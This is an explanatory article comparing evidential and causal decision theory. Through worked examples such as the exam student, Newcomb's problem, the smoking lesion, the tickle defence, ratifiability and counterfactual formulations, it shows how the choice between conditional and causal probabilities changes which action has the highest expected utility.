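# Evidential and causal decision theory: conditional probability, the do-operator, and value functions that include the action

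## What goes into the expected utility of an action?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. Under the standard rule, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory all use this rule, but they differ on which probability of a result to use for a given action. In some problems, this difference makes them rank the same two actions in opposite orders. All three theories are about how an agent ought to choose, so expected utility can still be a sound standard even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, it often fails to predict how people do choose.

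### Actions, states, outcomes and two kinds of number

Actions, or acts, are the things the agent can do. States are the ways the world might be that the agent can't control and that help determine the outcome. Outcomes are the results the agent cares about for their own sake. In the encyclopedia's example, someone going on a long walk can take an umbrella or leave it at home (the acts); it will rain or it won't (the states); and the walker will end up wet, or dry but encumbered, or dry and unencumbered (the outcomes). Exactly one act, one state and one outcome will occur.

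An action's expected utility depends on credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent values something, and it need not be proportional to money. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, imagines someone stranded on a cold night without the one dollar needed for the bus home. A stranger offers a choice between a dollar and a coin flip that pays $2.02 or nothing. The flip is worth $1.01 on average, but the first dollar gets the traveller home and a second adds little value. If a dollar is worth 100 units of utility and $2.02 is worth 102, the flip has an expected utility of only 51, compared with 100 for the certain dollar.

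The spacing between utilities matters as well as their order. Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.6 in rain, and values being dry and free at 10, dry and encumbered at 5, and wet at 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

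### The student's mistake

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that either she will pass, in which case studying is wasted effort, or she will fail, in which case studying is wasted effort too. So she had better not study. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts utilities to it:

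| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying has the higher utility in both columns. Decision theorists say that not studying *dominates* studying, and the student seems not to need any probabilities. If she gives passing the same probability p in both rows, the expected utility is 9p − 8 for studying and 7p − 2 for not studying. Not studying is therefore better by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4 whatever p is.

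The arithmetic is fine. The error lies in using one p for both rows, when studying changes the chance of passing. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Then:

- studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

Studying now has a slightly higher expected utility. If studying raised her chance of passing only to 80%, its expected utility would be −0.8 and she would do better to enjoy herself.

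She could also keep a single set of probabilities and redraw the columns. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook to which the chapter belongs, has the rule that which state obtains should not be affected by which act the agent chooses, and "will pass" breaks it. Better states would describe how her result hangs on her studying. Assuming that nobody passes *because* they didn't study, there are three of them:

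| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The totals are again 0.1 and −0.6. But the dominance has gone, since in the middle column studying is better.

The two repairs correspond to two versions of expected utility theory. The statistician L. J. Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic statement of expected utility, attached probabilities to the columns of the table, so every act shared them. Titelbaum notes that Savage's formula entails always preferring a dominant act, so anyone using the formula has to avoid tables like the student's first one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later let the probabilities vary from row to row. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes Jeffrey's method as a pair of tables, one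 for the desirability of each result and one for the probability of each state given each act.

### The formula

Jeffrey's pair of tables maps directly onto a general formula for the expected utility of an act a:

**EU(a) = Σ_o P_a(o) × V(o,a)**

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P_a(o) is the probability the agent uses for o when evaluating act a. The value function V(o,a) measures how good it is that the agent performs a and o occurs. For the student, the outcomes are passing and failing, P_study(pass) is 0.9, and V(pass, study) is 1.

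An act can change both the probability of an outcome, through P_a, and the value of that outcome, through V. Studying raises the chance of a pass from 0.2 to 0.9, but it lowers the value of a pass from 5 to 1 because the student has given up her fun. A change in either the probabilities or the values can reverse the ranking of the acts. The drop from 90% to 80% above reversed it through the probabilities. If studying were instead more tedious, and lowered her utility by one more unit whatever her result, its expected utility would fall from 0.1 to −0.9, which would reverse the ranking without changing any probability.

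Many presentations use U(o) where this formula has V(o,a). The two differ only in where they count the nuisance or enjoyment of the act itself. The walker's outcomes above included "dry and encumbered", so they already covered the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. The student's outcomes could likewise be described as "pass and no fun" or "pass and fun". If they are just "pass" and "fail", the value function has to depend on a to include the nuisance of studying. In the table, that nuisance varies with the outcome, and is 4 if she passes and 6 if she fails.

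### Conditional probability

How should the agent fill in P_a(o)? Probability theory has a ready candidate, the conditional probability of the outcome given the act:

**P(o|a) = P(o and a) / P(a)**

This is the credence that the outcome and the act both occur, divided by the credence that the act occurs. It is undefined if P(a) is zero. Suppose the student bases her credences on a class of 100 students. Of the 60 who studied, 54 passed, and of the 40 who did not, 8 passed. Her credence that she studies and passes is then 0.54, and her credence that she studies is 0.60, so P(pass|study) is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. Similarly, P(pass|don't study) is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2. Her unconditional credence in passing is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, which would have appeared in both rows of her first table.

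The order of the two terms matters. Of the 62 people who passed, 54 had studied, so P(study|pass) is 54/62, or about 0.87.

A conditional probability measures how strongly one thing is evidence for another, which can differ from how strongly it influences the other. When someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, the result raises the probability of heads on the next toss without affecting that toss. Similarly, if diligent people study more and would do better than others even without studying, then part of the gap between the student's 0.9 and 0.2 reflects who studies, and only the rest is the effect of studying. For P_a(o), evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability, while causal decision theory uses a probability of what the act would bring about. The two theories agree about the student if the whole gap is the effect of studying. In the next two examples, the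 outcome depends on something that the act does not influence at all.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in a 1969 paper. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, a predictor has forecast what the agent will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box.

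| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For simplicity, the agent cares only about money, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility however many the agent already has. The outcomes are the four sums in the table. If the agent gets the extra $1,000, it is counted in the outcome o, so V(o,a) here is the number of dollars in o and does not vary with the act.

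The predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. That is, the probability of a one-boxing forecast given that the agent one-boxes is 0.9, and so is the probability of a two-boxing forecast given that the agent two-boxes. "90% accurate" could also mean that 90% of the people forecast to one-box do so, and likewise for two-boxing, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility defines its predictor. Schmidtz and Wright use the probability of the forecast given the choice, and credit Isaac Levi with showing in 1975 that it doesn't determine the probability of the choice given the forecast, or vice versa.

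The two readings can give very different probabilities. Suppose the predictor forecasts that 900 of 1,000 players will take both boxes and 100 will take one, and 90% of each kind of forecast is correct. Then 90 of the 900 take one box, as do 90 of the 100, so the predictor correctly predicted only half of the 180 one-boxers. A one-boxer therefore has a 50% chance of finding the million, compared with 90% in the version used here.

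Like the student's first table, this one has a bottom row that is better in every column, by exactly $1,000. Whether the agent can trust that appearance this time is what the theories dispute. Schmidtz and Wright show that a different choice of columns makes it vanish:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

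Both tables describe the same boxes, predictor and payoffs. In the second, neither act has the higher payoff in every column, and the columns have the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, whichever act the agent chooses. So the agent needs a reason to use one set of columns rather than the other before a table can settle the problem.

### The smoking lesion

The second example has the same kind of structure as Newcomb's problem, but it involves a medical condition instead of an uncanny predictor. In the 1950s tobacco companies answered the evidence linking smoking to cancer by suggesting that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. Schmidtz and Wright call this the Fisher smoking hypothesis, after the statistician R. A. Fisher. It is false, since smoking does cause cancer, but decision theorists still use it as a thought experiment. An early use is in Stalnaker's *Letter to David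 Lewis*, written in May 1972 and published in 1980. The smoker in the letter thinks the common-cause explanation and the ordinary causal one are equally likely. In the version used here, the agent is certain of the common-cause explanation, and the cause is a lesion instead of a gene.

Half the population has the lesion. 80% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Whether or not they smoke, 50% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it get cancer.

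| Group | Share of the population | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 40% | 50% |
| Lesion, doesn't smoke | 10% | 50% |
| No lesion, smokes | 10% | 10% |
| No lesion, doesn't smoke | 40% | 10% |

The agent knows these figures but not whether they have the lesion themselves, and has no other evidence that would set them apart from the population at large. Cancer is worth −100 and smoking is worth +10, so the value function is:

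| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | +10 |
| Don't smoke | −100 | 0 |

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has the same table with every utility divided by ten (−9, 1, −10 and 0). Multiplying every utility by ten changes no ranking, so the two tables represent the same preferences.

The +10 for the pleasure of smoking belongs to the act. The outcomes are cancer and no cancer, and neither mentions smoking, so the pleasure enters only through the a in V(o,a). Unlike the student's lost fun, it is worth the same 10 units whether or not the agent gets cancer, and the agent is certain to get it by smoking. The −100 belongs to the outcome, and how much it counts against smoking depends on the probability of cancer the agent uses for P_smoke(cancer).

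## How does evidential decision theory condition on an action?

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), uses the conditional probability P(o|a) for P_a(o). Jeffrey treats acts as propositions, so before an agent decides, she has some credence in "I take both boxes", just as she does in a statement about the weather. She therefore already has both credences needed to calculate P(o|a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

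### Desirability and news value

Jeffrey gives a desirability V(A) to every proposition A in which the agent has some positive credence, whether or not A is an act. To calculate it, she divides the possibilities into cases S, exactly one of which is true. Such a division is a *partition*. Then:

**V(A) = Σ_S P(S|A) × V(A and S)**

If A is an act a and the cases are the outcomes o, this is the general formula for EU(a), with P(o|a) as the probability of o. V(o,a) is then the desirability of "a and o", so EDT can count the pleasure or nuisance of an act without adding anything to the theory. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, causal notions appear nowhere in the theory, even implicitly.

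Decision theorists also call V(A) the *news value* of A. It measures how good the agent would expect things to be if she learned only A. She can prefer news of a sunny day to news of a rainy one, even though she can't control the weather. For acts, the rule in *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* is to take the action "you most want to learn that you will do".

News of one thing usually brings news of another. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, imagines someone who means to commit suicide if she suffers dishonour:

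| | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Death and dishonour | 0.33 | 0 |
| Death without dishonour | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dishonour without death | 0.01 | −100 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 10 |

News of her death is worth 0.5 and news of her dishonour −2.9, so she prefers death. But news that she will live is worth 6.8, more than the 5.5 for news that she will keep her honour. This is because if she lives, she has almost certainly kept her honour too (0.33/0.34, or 97%), whereas if she keeps her honour, there is still a 50% chance that she dies.

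### Newcomb's problem

An evidential agent doesn't have to choose between the two tables for Newcomb's problem. If the columns are the two possible forecasts, she gets:

- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

If the columns are "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong", she multiplies the same pairs of numbers and adds them in a different order.

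The result holds for any partition. Suppose the agent splits a case S in two, according to whether a proposition T is true. Two terms now replace the term for S: P(S and T|A) × V(A and S and T) and a matching term for "not T". By Jeffrey's formula, these add up to the original term, P(S|A) × V(A and S), so splitting a case never changes the total. Since she can split any two partitions until they match, both must give the same V(A). *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a practical advantage of EDT, because an agent who can't think of suitable states can list the outcomes and weight each by P(o|a).

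Taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, but the probabilities differ between the rows, as they did in the student's exam. Conditioning on taking one box rather than both raises the probability of the million from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds $800,000 to the expected payoff at a cost of $1,000.

If the predictor is right with probability x whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box is worth 1,000,000x, and taking both is worth 1,000x + 1,001,000(1 − x), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000x. One box is better when 2,000,000x is more than 1,001,000, which means x only has to be more than 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss. In general, if the small prize is a fraction r of the large one, the threshold is (1 + r)/2. With prizes of 1 and 10, it would be 0.55.

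Weak correlations of this kind may be common. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give the examples of employers predicting whether their staff are trustworthy and parents predicting what their children intend. Another possible case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to confess. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other gets eight years. Neither can influence the other, but one of them thinks it 80% likely that her partner will do whatever she does. Counting each year in prison as −1, her expected value is −4 if she confesses and −2.4 if she stays silent, so under EDT she stays silent. She would do the same at any probability above two thirds.

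### The smoking lesion

Half the population smokes, made up of 40% who have the lesion and 10% who don't. P(lesion|smoke) is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and in the same way P(lesion|abstain) is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. From these the agent can work out the probability of cancer given each act:

- P(cancer|smoke) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42
- P(cancer|abstain) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

The desirabilities follow:

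- smoking: 0.42 × (−90) + 0.58 × 10 = −32
- abstaining: 0.18 × (−100) + 0.82 × 0 = −18

So she abstains under EDT. Dividing the cases by lesion instead of by cancer gives the same numbers. Smoking with the lesion is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40, and smoking without it is worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. The weighted average is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 0 = −32.

Conditioning on smoking raises her probability of cancer by 24 percentage points, which lowers the expected value of smoking by 24 units, and the pleasure adds 10. She would smoke only if the pleasure were worth more than 24. The calculation would be the same if smoking caused cancer instead of merely indicating it.

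### Managing the news

The agent is certain that smoking does her no harm. If she has the lesion, smoking is worth −40 to her and abstaining −50. If she doesn't have it, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10. Either way, abstaining loses her 10 units of pleasure and only makes her more confident that she doesn't have the lesion. The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Critics hold that the point of choosing is to bring about good results rather than to receive signs of them.

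An evidential agent will even pay to avoid information. Suppose someone threatens to show her what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays £100,000. Looking wouldn't change the contents, but once she has seen them, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* the predictor is right 95% of the time, so the expected value is £51,000 for taking both boxes and £950,000 for taking only the opaque one. She therefore does better to pay and take only the closed box, which has an expected value of £850,000 after the payment.

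### The tickle defence

In Newcomb's problem, a supporter of EDT can defend one-boxing because one-boxers end up richer. In the lesion case, supporters instead deny that EDT leads the agent to abstain. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably does so by giving them an urge to smoke, and the agent can notice whether she has the urge before she decides. If she has it, she already has evidence of the lesion, and choosing to smoke gives her no more. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the tickle defence because it depends on the lesion producing something noticeable, like a tickle.

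For example, suppose there are 1,600 people, half of whom have the lesion. Seven eighths of the people with the lesion feel the urge, compared with one eighth of the people without it. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90% of the people who feel the urge smoke, as do 10% of the people who don't feel it. So, as before, 80% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of people without it.

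| Group | People | People with the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 720 | 630 | 87.5% |
| Urge, doesn't smoke | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| No urge, smokes | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| No urge, doesn't smoke | 720 | 90 | 12.5% |

Among people who feel the urge, smokers are no more likely than abstainers to have the lesion, so an agent who knows she has the urge puts her probability of cancer at 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.45 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth −35 and abstaining −45. If she knows she doesn't have the urge, the probability is 0.15, and smoking is worth −5 and abstaining −15. She smokes in both cases, because smoking is better by exactly the 10 units of pleasure it gives. Knowing whether she has the urge gives her the same margin that a statistician would get by adjusting for the lesion as a common cause.

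The original example assumes that the agent has no evidence that sets her apart from the rest of the population. The tickle defence is, in effect, the claim that a real smoker always has such evidence. The defence works only if she knows whether she has the urge, she has some chance of acting either way, and the lesion affects smoking only through the urge.

This last assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. Let d be the amount by which smoking, rather than abstaining, raises her credence in the lesion once she has taken the urge into account. Cancer is 40 percentage points more likely with the lesion, so the bad news lowers the expected utility of smoking by 40d units, while the pleasure adds 10. She smokes as long as d is below 0.25, though the corresponding difference in the population as a whole is 0.6.

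But suppose the lesion also weakens people's resolve in a way they can't feel, so that among people with the urge, 90% of those with the lesion smoke and only 30% of those without it do. Her credence that she has the lesion is then 95% conditional on smoking and 50% conditional on abstaining. With d at 0.45, smoking is worth −38 and abstaining −30, so EDT again recommends abstaining. The defence therefore depends on how the lesion works and how well she knows herself. Sobel (1986) reports in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that Eells himself thought it desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents as well.

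In Newcomb's problem the agent has no obvious urge to notice, so Eells argued that a rational agent also monitors her own deliberation. She calculates the desirability of each act, notices which one she is leaning towards, treats that leaning as evidence, and recalculates until nothing changes. By then, he argued, her act gives her no further evidence about anything she thinks it doesn't influence. Her credence in the million would be the same for both choices, and taking both boxes would be worth exactly 1,000 more.

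Sobel grants all of this for the sake of argument and replies that it helps only where one act is better in every column. His counterexample is set in a cinema. The agent wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. She also believes that, if and only if there is popcorn, a message flashes on the screen too fast to notice consciously, and that she will go for popcorn if and only if the message influences her. Sobel describes the payoffs only in words, but numbers make the problem easier to follow:

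| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Don't go | −5 | 0 |

Let her credence that there is popcorn be 0.05 overall, 0.95 if she goes and 0.01 if she doesn't. Going is then worth 9 and staying −0.05. Finding that she leans towards going makes her more confident that there is popcorn, which strengthens the case for going. She ends up walking to the lobby, though she began nearly sure there was nothing to buy. If her credence were 0.05 whether or not she went, going would be worth −9 and staying −0.25.

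The case is less decisive than Sobel suggests. An agent who knows that her leaning came from her own arithmetic has little reason to attribute it to a hidden message, unless she thinks the message also caused the arithmetic. But Sobel is right that making the act uninformative by the end of deliberation is not enough, because the agent may have misled herself before then.

### Ratifiable choices

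In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey tried changing the rule so that an agent should make only *ratifiable* decisions. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent finally decides on it, no other option has a higher desirability. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's slogan, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

The test needs a gap between deciding and doing. An agent might decide to take one box and then, through some slip, take both. Suppose that the predictor forecasts her decision and that a slip would tell her nothing more about the forecast. Supposing a decision to take one box then sets her credence in the million at 0.9, whichever she ends up taking:

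| Supposed decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Both boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

If she decides on one box, she would do better to take both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable, but two-boxing is. In the lesion example, given a decision to smoke, smoking is worth −32 and abstaining −42. Given a decision to abstain, smoking is worth −8 and abstaining −18. Smoking is better either way, so only smoking is ratifiable. The proposal was attractive because it reversed evidential decision theory's verdicts in both examples, and Jeffrey thought it could do so without mentioning causes.

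The ratifiability requirement failed in cases where not carrying out a decision is itself evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a prisoner's dilemma in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other as well. Suppose one of them decides to confess. If she then stays silent, that is evidence that her partner is also silent, which makes silence better than confessing. Confessing is therefore no longer ratifiable, while silence is. Jeffrey was sure that confessing was still right, and gave up the requirement. Sobel finds it hard to imagine accidents that would stop both prisoners together, but argues that the popcorn problem defeats ratifiability anyway, because going can be ratifiable in that problem when staying is not.

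There are also cases where no option meets the requirement. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a "mean demon" who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a penalty of 50 or 100 for that act and nothing for the other. Whichever act she decides on, she would do better to switch. Skyrms also shows that a precise definition of ratifiability has to start by identifying states that the agent's acts don't influence. This requires the causal judgments that the proposal was meant to avoid, and once the agent has identified those states, she could apply Savage's formula directly, without asking which acts are ratifiable.

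Jeffrey eventually concluded that Newcomb problems are not real decision problems. In an ordinary choice, P(outcome|act) stays the same while the agent makes up her mind. In the lesion case, P(cancer|lesion) stays the same, but P(cancer|smoke) changes with her credence that she has the lesion. If that credence rises from 0.5 to 0.95, smoking has a value of −39.5 and abstaining −43, so the ranking reverses. He also complained that Newcomb's problem gives the agent too much information, including how likely she is to take one box. If the probability of a correct forecast is 0.9 given either choice, and the probability of one-boxing given a one-boxing forecast is also 0.9, her credence that she will take one box must be exactly 0.5. But an agent facing the two boxes still has to choose, and Jeffrey's conclusion gives her no way to do so.

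### Actions with probability zero

P(o|a) is undefined when P(a) is zero. If a student is certain that she will study, her probability of passing given that she doesn't study is therefore undefined, even if she is sure that not studying would be a disaster. EDT then can't assign a value to not studying, so it can't compare that option with studying.

People are seldom that certain about what they will do, but an agent that can predict itself may be. Suppose it knows that it follows EDT and works out that it will take one box. Its credence in taking both boxes falls to zero and the value of taking both becomes undefined, so it can no longer make the comparison that favoured one box. Skyrms proves a related result for an agent who uses Savage's formula, with states her acts don't influence, and who knows in advance that she will maximise expected utility. Such an agent must already give probability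 zero to every act that is not ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem that includes taking one box, so the evidential value of one-boxing is undefined for her and can't conflict with her choice.

One remedy is for the agent to keep a small positive credence in every act, so that the conditional probabilities are defined. Everitt and colleagues build this into their model of the agent. They also assume that the agent's actual choices follow a fixed rule, so it gives some probability to things it will never do. If the student has a credence of one in a million that she won't study, and thinks failing is four times as likely as passing if she doesn't, P(pass|don't study) is 0.2 as before. But this number now depends on what she thinks could explain such an unlikely event. If only a serious illness would stop her studying, it is her chance of passing while seriously ill.

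Another remedy is to value the rejected act at the limit its value approaches as its probability goes to zero. Skyrms tests this with a "nice demon", who never errs and rewards the agent for doing as predicted, with 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. The evidential values are 1 and 2 throughout her deliberation, so the limits are too. If she nevertheless settles on act 1, she is certain that the demon predicted it, so at the moment of choice Savage's formula gives act 2 a value of 0, while the limit is 2. Skyrms proves that no coherent process of deliberation in which these conditional probabilities change smoothly can remove such disagreements for every starting point. This counts against the hope behind Eells's defence, though Skyrms allows that its supporters might rule out starting points like this one.

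### Sequences of choices

An agent that makes several choices in a row has more than one thing it could condition on. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that alternates between acting and observing, in a world with a hidden state that may influence both what it sees and what it does. A *policy* is a rule giving the next action for every possible history. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, π the policy from now on and e the next observation. EDT then has two natural extensions:

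- the action-evidential version uses P(e|h, a)
- the policy-evidential version uses P(e|h, π)

They coincide when only one choice remains, but can otherwise differ. To show this, Everitt and colleagues replace the lesion with a parasite. Half of all agents have the parasite, and being ill with it is worth −10. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 for a cure. An agent that doesn't see the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it is infected and 1 if it is healthy. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, and petting is worth 1. An evidential agent that met the kitten would not pet it, for the same reason that it would not smoke in the lesion problem.

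Seeing the doctor is worth −4 in both versions. In the action-evidential version, deciding to stay away doesn't change the agent's probability of infection, since infected and healthy agents stay away equally often. The agent has a 0.4 chance of being infected and meeting no kitten, and a 0.6 chance of meeting one. If it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, its probability of infection is 1/21. Staying away is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on both staying away and not petting. Its probability of infection falls to 11/31, which makes staying away worth about −3.5, so the agent stays away.

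That second number depends heavily on how the model handles agents that meet no kitten. They still make a second choice, which has no consequences and which the model treats as a coin toss. The policy requires a "no" there as well, which excludes half of these agents, all of whom are infected. Without the idle choice, the same calculation gives about −5.1, and the agent goes to the doctor in both versions. The definitions still differ, but this example doesn't show that planning to leave the kitten alone is in itself evidence against having the parasite.

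Causal decision theory has only one extension. Everitt and colleagues prove that the probability of the next observation is the same whether a causal agent considers its next action or its whole policy, because the agent doesn't treat its own future actions as evidence about the present.

Everitt and colleagues also let the agent look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, both evidential versions take only the opaque box without looking inside, which is worth $990,000. On the policy-evidential calculation, looking and then taking only that box, whatever it contains, is also worth $990,000. But the agent could not keep to that plan, because once it had seen the contents, taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more. They therefore allow only policies that the agent would still choose to follow at every later step.

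## What does causal decision theory use instead of conditional probability?

Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the formula EU(a) = Σ_o P_a(o) × V(o,a), but sets P_a(o) to the probability that a would bring about o, or leave it in place. Four versions appeared between the mid-1970s and 1981. Armendt credits them to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, to Skyrms, to Lewis and to Sobel. The versions calculate P_a(o) in different ways, but an agent who follows any of them takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

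### The probability of a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something were the case, such as "if I took one box, I would get a million". Philosophers write a □→ o for "if I did a, o would result". On Stalnaker's 1968 account, a □→ o is true if o holds in the nearest world where the agent does a, meaning the possible world otherwise most like the actual one.

In his 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker suggested replacing P(o|a) with the probability of this conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper developed the idea and made it public in a 1978 paper. With V(o,a) as the value function, the formula is:

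**EU(a) = Σ_o P(a □→ o) × V(o,a)**

Stalnaker attached the utility to the act and the state together, as V(o,a) does. In Gibbard and Harper's own formula, as Dorst presents it in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the value depends only on the outcome, so the outcome's description has to include any pleasure or nuisance in the act.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If the box is full, it would be full if the agent took one box, and it would also be full if she took both. Both counterfactuals therefore have the same probability as "the box is full". Call this probability q:

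- one box: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever q is, so the predictor's accuracy can change q but not the ranking. For example, if an agent is 95% sure she will take both boxes and the predictor is 90% accurate, q is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. Taking one box is then worth 140,000, and taking both is worth 141,000.

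The prisoner's dilemma works the same way. If q is now the probability that the other prisoner confesses, confessing is worth −5q and staying silent is worth −1 − 7q. Confessing is better by 1 + 2q, so she confesses no matter how similar she thinks the two prisoners are.

P_a(o) has to include outcomes that the act doesn't cause but would leave in place, so "choose the act with the best effects" isn't quite an accurate summary of CDT. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, discusses an example from Brian Hedden. You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock theirs aside and break the window instead. Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing is worth -1. If you counted only the effects of your own acts, throwing would be worth 9 and doing nothing 0. But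 the window breaks either way, so doing nothing is worth 10.

Hedden would rename the theory "counterfactual decision theory". Gallow thinks the old name is fine, because "causal" refers to what the agent can influence. Your throw would cause the window to break, but you have no influence over whether it breaks, because it would break even if you didn't throw.

### Reasoning back from the act to its causes

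Suppose the predictor is perfect, and someone has just taken both boxes and walked away with $1,000. Gallow points out that many people can hear both of these as true:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so you would have got the million.
- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two, so you would have got nothing.

The counterfactual in which the agent gets the million is a *backtracking* one, which runs from the act back to what must have happened earlier to produce it, and then forward to the result. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives an everyday example. Someone who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at 8am. It seems true that if they had got up at 6am, they would have gone to bed at 10pm.

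If the counterfactuals are read as backtracking, an agent facing the 90% predictor would assign probability 0.9 to "if I took one box, it would be full." The Gibbard–Harper formula would then give her the same values as EDT. Causal theorists therefore need a reading that holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences.

The case for this reading is clearest when someone is making a decision. Suppose the same sleeper went to bed at midnight and is deciding at 6am whether to get up. "If I got up now, I would have gone to bed at ten, so I would be well rested" might be true in the backtracking sense, but it's no reason to get up, because getting up won't give the sleeper two more hours of sleep.

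*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that the English subjunctive always excludes backtracking, but allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a conditional that does. Interventionist versions of CDT, which represent a choice as setting a variable in a causal graph, make this stipulation explicitly. The stipulation is legitimate, but the agent needs to know what her choice influences before she can tell what to hold fixed, so she can't use these counterfactuals to find out what it influences.

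Gallow also discusses a worry that counterfactuals don't always match causal influence if the laws of nature are deterministic. If the laws and the distant past together fix everything that happens, then had the agent chosen differently, either the past or the laws would apparently have been different too, even though she influences neither. Gallow responds by rejecting both of those counterfactuals when they are read causally.

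### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's version, from 1981, doesn't need the agent to assign a probability to each counterfactual separately. She divides the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*. Each is a full statement of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. If C(K) is her credence in the hypothesis K, the expected utility of an act A is:

**EU(A) = Σ_K C(K) × V(A and K)**

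In the earlier example of the student's exam, the dependency hypotheses are "passes either way", "passes only if she studies" and "fails either way", with credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. In Newcomb's problem, they are "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do".

V here is Jeffrey's desirability, the value function EDT uses. Jeffrey's rule holds for any partition, including this one, so the evidential value of A is the sum of C(K|A) × V(A and K). Lewis's formula differs only in using C(K) instead of C(K|A).

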